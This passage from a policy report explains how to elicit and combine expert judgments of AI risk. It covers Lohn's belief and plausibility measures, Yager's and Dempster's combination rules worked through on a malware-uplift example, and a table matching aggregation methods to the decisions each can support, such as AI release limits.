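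In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a harm, as well as how likely it is. He defines belief as the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility as one minus the strength of the evidence against it. His example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. Someone who guessed from the visible sides would say 1/3.

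The same probability can represent very different states of knowledge. Lohn calculates it as the evidence for a claim divided by the total evidence for and against. An expert who assigns 0.25 to the evidence for a catastrophe and 0.75 to the evidence against gets 25%. An expert who assigns 0.001 for and 0.003 against, and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance, also gets 25%.

To see how two experts combine, take the claim that a certain AI system would let a crew succeed in more than half of its attempts at building malware. One expert puts the evidence at 0.6 for, 0.1 against and 0.3 unknown. The other says 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying every pair of entries gives

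for = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33

against = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.24

unknown = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

conflict = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.31

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.33 and a plausibility of 0.76. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 0.48 and 0.65. The two experts' probabilities would be 86% and 17%, with an average of 51%. The average doesn't show that the experts disagree sharply and that both admit to large gaps in what they know, so a reader could mistake it for a considered view that the claim is a toss-up.

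Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If two people have each read one article and put the evidence for a claim at 0.15 and 0.20, with everything else unknown, the rules give a belief of 0.32. That is reasonable if they read different articles, but it counts the evidence twice if they read the same one. Lohn suggests a formula similar to averaging for that case and acknowledges that the choice of rule can change the result.

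The method doesn't make the experts more reliable either. Lohn accepts that people might judge belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, because they have had less practice. He mainly argues that belief and plausibility are better for communicating risk. He also thinks ordinary probability is often suitable for cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics. Belief and plausibility therefore seem most useful for claims like the one about the new AI system, not for every step of a ransomware attack.

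### What each option is good enough for

Enforcing a risk limit requires stronger evidence than choosing between defences. Jackson and colleagues note that it may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the risk. They add that most current models are poorly suited to this because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen.

| Option | Decisions it can support | Decisions it cannot support alone |
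|---|---|---|
| Equal weights after discussion | Choosing between defences, if the ranking is the same for nearly every expert | Applying a fixed risk limit |
| Forecasters with a record elsewhere | Planning that depends on how common attacks are | Judging how much an AI system helps with a technical step |
| Reciprocal scoring and peer prediction | Choosing which questions and arguments deserve more study | Deciding which of two disagreeing panels to believe |
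| Simulated experts | Finding unclear questions before people answer them, and choosing which parameters to give to human experts | Approving the release of an AI system |
| Separate results, bounds, belief and plausibility | Acting on a cautious bound, or paying for research where the gap is widest | Ranking options whose ranges overlap |

A cautious bound can settle a release decision without weighting the experts. If a single credible estimate above the 50% limit from the malware example were enough to block a release, panel A's figure for the hardest exercise would block it, whatever panel B estimated. But one expert with an extreme view could then block any release, and a developer could avoid the limit by leaving worried experts off the panel. The rule would have to specify beforehand who chooses the experts and how many of them must give an estimate above the limit to block a release.
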